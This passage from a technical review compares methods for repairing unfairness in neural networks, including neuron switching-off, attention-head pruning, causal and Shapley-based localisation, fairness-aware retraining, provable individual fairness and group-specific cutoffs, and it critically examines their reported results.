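| Adult, race | 8.3 → 5.0 | 0.667 → 0.656 | 85.1% → 84.9% |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.5 → 2.9 | 0.967 → 0.954 | 96.9% → 95.7% |
| COMPAS, race | 3.0 → 2.2 | 0.967 → 0.954 | 96.9% → 95.7% |
| Bank, age | 14.7 → 7.3 | 0.553 → 0.537 | 84.0% → 88.8% |
| Default, sex | 9.0 → 2.7 | 0.530 → 0.519 | 76.9% → 79.0% |
| MEPS, race | 20.6 → 8.4 | 0.533 → 0.507 | 78.8% → 85.3% |

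The gap narrowed in six of the seven cases, and accuracy also rose on three datasets. But that rise is less impressive than it looks. The team explain that switching off neurons made these networks predict the negative class more often, and most people in these datasets belong to that class. On Bank, where 88% of people are in the negative class, a model that always predicted "negative" would be about as accurate as the repaired one.

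Fewer positive predictions can also narrow the gap between groups without making the model treat them more equally. If true-positive rates of 60% and 40% both fall by half, the gap drops from 20 points to 10, but the model misses more qualified people in both groups. The results don't include rates for each group, so it isn't clear how much of NeuFair's improvement came from this.

The repairs also worked less well on new data. On Bank, the gap fell to 0.9 points on the data used to guide the search but only to 7.3 on the test data. The F1 limit applied only to the search data, and on the MEPS test data F1 fell by about 5%. On COMPAS, where the gap between the sexes was already small, the repair widened it in five of the ten runs.

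The choice of search algorithm made little difference. A random walk, which accepts every change and remembers the best result, left a smaller test gap than simulated annealing in three of the seven cases. To see how close annealing comes to the best answer, the team also spent 60 hours trying all 43 million allowed combinations on a network with 32 hidden neurons. In one hour, annealing found the best combination for two of five networks and came within 0.1 points of the smallest gap for the others.

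### Switching off parts of a language model

NeuFair has to run the network for every combination it tries, which is too slow for a large language model. *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to such models by switching off attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier words when it predicts the next one. Llama-2-7B, the largest of the six models tested, has 1,024 heads, and testing one combination of them took about 13 minutes.

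The team therefore trained two small networks to predict the effects of switching off any set of heads. One predicts bias and the other predicts perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts real text. Simulated annealing then minimises

ε × predicted bias + (1 − ε) × predicted perplexity,

where ε (epsilon) sets the importance of bias. The small networks take a fraction of a millisecond per combination, but gathering training data for them and training them took about 1,900 GPU hours for a set of roughly 27,000 examples.

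This measure of bias applies to generated text rather than decisions. The team prompted each model with sentences about different gender groups, scored the toxicity of its responses, and added up how far each group's score was from the average. If three groups scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the bias would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2.

Bias fell by 21% to 41%, while perplexity rose by 6% to 20%. In four of the six models, the method did better on both measures than an earlier method that scores each attention head separately. For Llama-2-7B, the earlier method reduced bias less but didn't raise perplexity.

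These experiments also show why a search shouldn't score fairness alone. When the team searched only for low bias in GPT-Neo-125M, a small model, perplexity rose from about 36 to 20 million. A model with perplexity that high produces gibberish, which has little bias because it is equally meaningless for every group. When the score included both bias and perplexity, bias was slightly higher but perplexity was only 42.

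Reducing gender bias also reduced the bias scores for race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. This is encouraging because editing facts in language models has harmed some groups. But the lower scores may partly reflect a general drop in toxicity. If every group's toxicity score halves, the bias score halves too, even though the relative differences between groups stay the same.

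### Finding neurons by cause or contribution

CARE, a tool that Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) presented in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, looks for the neurons that cause unfair decisions. It fixes one neuron's output at a chosen value, runs the network on many pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute, and averages the difference between the two predictions across all pairs. It repeats this for every hidden neuron and selects the 10% with the greatest effect.

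CARE then adjusts the selected neurons' weights with particle swarm optimisation, starting from their trained values. It minimises

(1 − α) × share of people treated unfairly + α × (1 − accuracy).

A decision counts as unfair to a person if changing only their protected attribute would change it. The parameter α sets how much weight the repair gives to accuracy, and it had a large effect on a network trained on the Bank data. With α = 0.1, the repair reduced the difference in favourable predictions between age groups to 0.1 percentage points. With α = 0.9, the difference was 3.7 points, but the network was more accurate than before the repair.

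In six tests on three datasets, CARE narrowed the difference in favourable predictions between groups by 62% on average, while accuracy fell by up to three percentage points. Its developers describe all six repairs as successful, but only three met their own target of a difference below one percentage point. The German Credit networks were 100% accurate before and after repair, which is implausible for applicants not seen in training and suggests that accuracy was measured on the training data.

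These differences may also be a poor guide to those between real groups, because the team measured them on artificial people whose features were independent of one another. They therefore reflect only the direct effect of the protected attribute and miss any gap that arises through correlated features.

CARE's most useful result for fairness repair is a comparison of ways to choose neurons, including a random baseline, which the FairFLRep study lacks. The table shows averages of the six individual results.

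| Neurons that the search could change | Reduction in unfairness | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal effect | 62% | 1.5 points |
| Chosen by gradient | 74% | 17.8 points |
| Chosen at random | 74% | 11.8 points |
| All | 68% | 20.1 points |

Adjusting random neurons reduced unfairness more than adjusting the ones CARE chose, but it also lowered accuracy much more. In these tests, good localisation helped preserve correct predictions but wasn't necessary for making the network look fairer. The search over all neurons had the same time limit as CARE and didn't converge, so it might have done better with more time.

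SHARPEN, the Shapley-based tool from 2026, follows a similar plan. It estimates how much each layer contributes to the unwanted behaviour, then searches the highest-ranked layers for the neurons most responsible. The method is clearest for backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a network, because SHARPEN can compare the attacked network with a clean one. An unfair network usually has no fair counterpart, so it is less clear what SHARPEN should compare it with.

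To find new weights, SHARPEN uses an algorithm called CMA-ES. It draws candidate changes from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. It also learns which weights should change together. The score to minimise is a weighted sum of four terms:

- the remaining unfairness, relative to the original
- any loss of accuracy
- the difference between the network's internal activity on problem inputs and on normal inputs
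- the size of the change to the weights.

The search gets no credit for raising accuracy above its original level, so it has no reason to trade fairness for extra accuracy.

In five tests on income and credit data, Sun and colleagues found that SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78% on average and accuracy by 1.8%. The best competing method reduced unfairness by 68% and accuracy by 4.0%. Localisation mattered more than it had for CARE. In the test on race and income, repairing the neurons SHARPEN chose reduced unfairness by 91%, compared with 36% for randomly chosen neurons.

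The SHARPEN paper ranks methods by subtracting the percentage loss of accuracy from the percentage reduction in unfairness. This score is a poor guide to a method's usefulness. About three-quarters of people in the income data have low incomes, so a model that predicted "low income" for everyone would be about 76% accurate, compared with 88% for the original model, and would have zero unfairness. It would score about 86, while SHARPEN averaged 74 on these data. The paper also defines unfairness as a difference between groups but says that its experiments focus on individual fairness, so it is unclear what the unfairness figures measure.

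### Retraining with attention to selected neurons

RUNNER, a method that Li, Cao and colleagues introduced in *RUNNER* in 2024, finds neurons responsible for group gaps and then retrains the network. Approval rates and error rates depend on yes-or-no decisions, which don't have useful gradients, so RUNNER uses the difference between groups' average predicted probabilities instead. It estimates how much removing a neuron would change this difference:

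importance = (gradient of the difference × the neuron's weights)².

RUNNER retrains the network to minimise the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty for each selected neuron whose average output differs between groups. Because retraining can make other neurons unfair, RUNNER repeats the selection during retraining. It also draws equally large samples from each group, so a minority has as much influence as the majority. Retraining changes all the network's weights, so RUNNER is less like a patch than the other methods.

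The table shows its results when the aim was equalised odds. The gap is the sum of the differences between groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. The LSAC data cover whether law students pass the bar exam.

| Data | Gap, before → after (points) | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9.6 → 8.2 | 85.0% → 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 34.8 → 4.6 | 65.3% → 65.1% |
| Credit | 34.3 → 17.9 | 65.0% → 66.0% |
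| LSAC | 2.4 → 1.8 | 84.1% → 67.1% |

On COMPAS, RUNNER removed most of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. On LSAC, it removed only about half a point of a small gap, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Li and colleagues report only a minor decline in performance because they focus on average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. On LSAC, average precision fell only from 0.925 to 0.908. The network could evidently still rank students well, so much of the lost accuracy probably came from a badly placed cutoff. When the aim is equalised odds, RUNNER also samples passes and failures equally, which could shift the predicted probabilities and make the old cutoff unsuitable.

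Some repair papers use "group" to mean a class that the network predicts. In *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization*, Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2022) repaired networks that confused two classes, such as cats and dogs, or that confused one of two classes with a third class more often than the other. Four of their five methods emphasize the affected classes during retraining, and the fifth scales down the network's scores for those classes. They count a repair as successful if it reduces the targeted error by more than 25% and overall accuracy by less than 1%.

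### Guaranteeing fairness for individuals

The methods above test fairness on samples, so they can miss unfair decisions about people outside those samples. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, which provides a proof of fairness. For each person in the repair data, ProF proves that the repaired network gives the same decision to that person and anyone who differs from them only in protected attributes. A broader version also covers people with small differences in other attributes, such as a few years of age.

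ProF checks these people all at once. It takes the range of possible inputs and calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could output. For example, a lending network might approve applicants whose final score is at least zero. If the lowest and highest possible scores are 0.1 and 0.6, everyone in the input range gets a loan. If they are −0.2 and 0.3, the decision might depend on a protected attribute.

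ProF first trains the earlier layers to narrow these ranges, while also training on a small set of ordinary data to preserve performance. This gives the last layer similar inputs for similar people but doesn't guarantee that they get the same decision. ProF then writes the required decisions as mathematical constraints and uses a solver to find changes to the last layer that satisfy all of them.

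The calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones because the calculation may combine neuron outputs that no single input could produce together. A guarantee based on these wider ranges is still valid, but the repair may change the network more than necessary. ProF reduces this problem by using more precise ranges in the second step.

The guarantee covers only the regions around the people in the repair data, so Ma and colleagues measured the effect on everyone else. ProF reduced individual unfairness by 96% on the full datasets and by 93% across the whole input space, compared with 71% and 73% for the best competing method.

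Even a guarantee that covered everyone would not ensure group fairness. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least five years of credit history and never considers race. Changing only an applicant's race would not change the decision, so ProF would have nothing to repair. But if 60% of the majority and 30% of the minority have a history that long, the minority's approval rate is half the majority's. The looser version of the guarantee wouldn't help, because the groups differ by more than a small amount.

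Repairing individual fairness can widen a group gap. If the lender had tried to close the gap by requiring only three years of history from minority applicants, two people with four years could get different decisions because of their race. A repair could remove this difference by requiring five years from everyone, but that would bring the gap back.

### Separate cutoffs for each group

The simplest alternative to repairing weights is to give each group its own cutoff. A lender could approve majority applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5 and minority applicants whose probability is above 0.4. Hardt, Price and Srebro developed this approach in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) explains that the approach can equalise error rates without retraining the model, using some randomness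 where necessary.

In the lending model, suppose a lower cutoff for minority applicants raised approvals from 80 to 90 of the 100 who were qualified, and from 20 to 35 of the 100 who were unqualified. The true-positive-rate gap would disappear, and overall accuracy would fall only from 88% to 87.5%. But the false-positive-rate gap would grow from 10 points to 25.

Closing both gaps would lower accuracy more. The lender could follow the model for three-quarters of majority applicants, chosen at random, and toss a coin for the rest. The majority would then have a true-positive rate of 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%, the same as the minority's. Overall accuracy would fall to 80%, an extreme case of levelling down. If the model's scores can't support more than 80% accuracy for the minority, no combination of cutoffs and coin tosses could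 equalise both error rates with higher overall accuracy.

Separate cutoffs for each group work as well as weight repair when the model ranks people well within each group but scores one group too low. If every minority applicant's predicted probability is 0.1 too low, lowering that group's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 corrects this exactly. Weight repair has an advantage when the model ranks people badly within one group, because new weights can put a qualified applicant ahead of an unqualified one in the same group, which moving a cutoff can't do. The network's inputs must still contain the information needed to tell the two applicants apart.

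Cutoffs are also less likely than patches to look fair only on the data used to choose them, because there are just two numbers to set. The estimates can still be unreliable if a group is small.

The main practical difficulty with separate cutoffs is that the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision. Weight repair needs this information only for the repair data. To equalise error rates, both approaches also need correct labels for people in each group. Separate cutoffs can't help a gender classifier treat women and men equally, because choosing the right cutoff would require knowing the person's gender. They also violate the individual standard that ProF guarantees, because two people with the same score can get different decisions. In some settings they are illegal, as in US employment tests, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff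 scores based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

None of the main comparisons in the NeuFair, CARE, SHARPEN and RUNNER papers includes the method of Hardt and his co-authors.

| Method | What it changes | How it takes account of accuracy | Comparison with separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuFair | Switches off hidden neurons | Limits the loss of F1 | None |
| Attention Pruning | Switches off attention heads | Weighs perplexity against bias | Not applicable to generated text |
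| CARE | Weights of selected neurons | Weighs accuracy against unfairness | None |
| SHARPEN | Weights of selected neurons | Weighs lost accuracy against unfairness | None |
| RUNNER | All weights, with a penalty on selected neurons | Includes the usual training loss | A restricted version |
| ProF | Earlier layers, then the last layer | Includes the usual training loss in the first step | Cutoffs would break its standard |

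Dasu and colleagues discuss the cutoff method but tested NeuFair only against DICE, which switches off a single neuron. They object that the cutoff method relies on randomness, which is a fair concern because few applicants would accept a decision made at random. Citing Woodworth and colleagues, they also object that it requires the best possible classifier. That is too strong, because the method can equalise the error rates of an imperfect classifier, as the lending example shows, though the result may be less accurate than a model trained to be fair from the start.

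Li and colleagues came closest to a direct test by comparing RUNNER with reject-option classification, which changes decisions the model is unsure about. When the model's score falls within a band around 0.5, this method gives the disadvantaged group the favourable decision and the advantaged group the unfavourable one. This is the same as using a different cutoff for each group, at equal distances from 0.5, such as 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows the gap in favourable predictions between the groups, followed by accuracy.

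| Data | Original | Reject-option classification | RUNNER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17.0 points / 85.0% | 8.2 points / 84.5% | 4.8 points / 83.8% |
| COMPAS | 17.4 points / 65.5% | 4.9 points / 63.6% | 0.6 points / 64.9% |
| Credit | 13.4 points / 68.2% | 15.0 points / 69.5% | 5.6 points / 65.4% |
| LSAC | 0.7 points / 83.9% | 0.4 points / 84.7% | 0.4 points / 84.0% |

RUNNER was clearly better on COMPAS, with both a smaller gap and higher accuracy. On Adult and Credit, it left a smaller gap but was less accurate. On LSAC, reject-option classification left the same gap as RUNNER and was slightly more accurate. Reject-option classification did worse when the aim was equalised odds, widening the gap on Adult and LSAC. This is unsurprising, because it always moves the two groups' cutoffs by equal amounts in opposite directions. A fairer test would set each group's cutoff independently and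 compare the methods' accuracy at the same gap.
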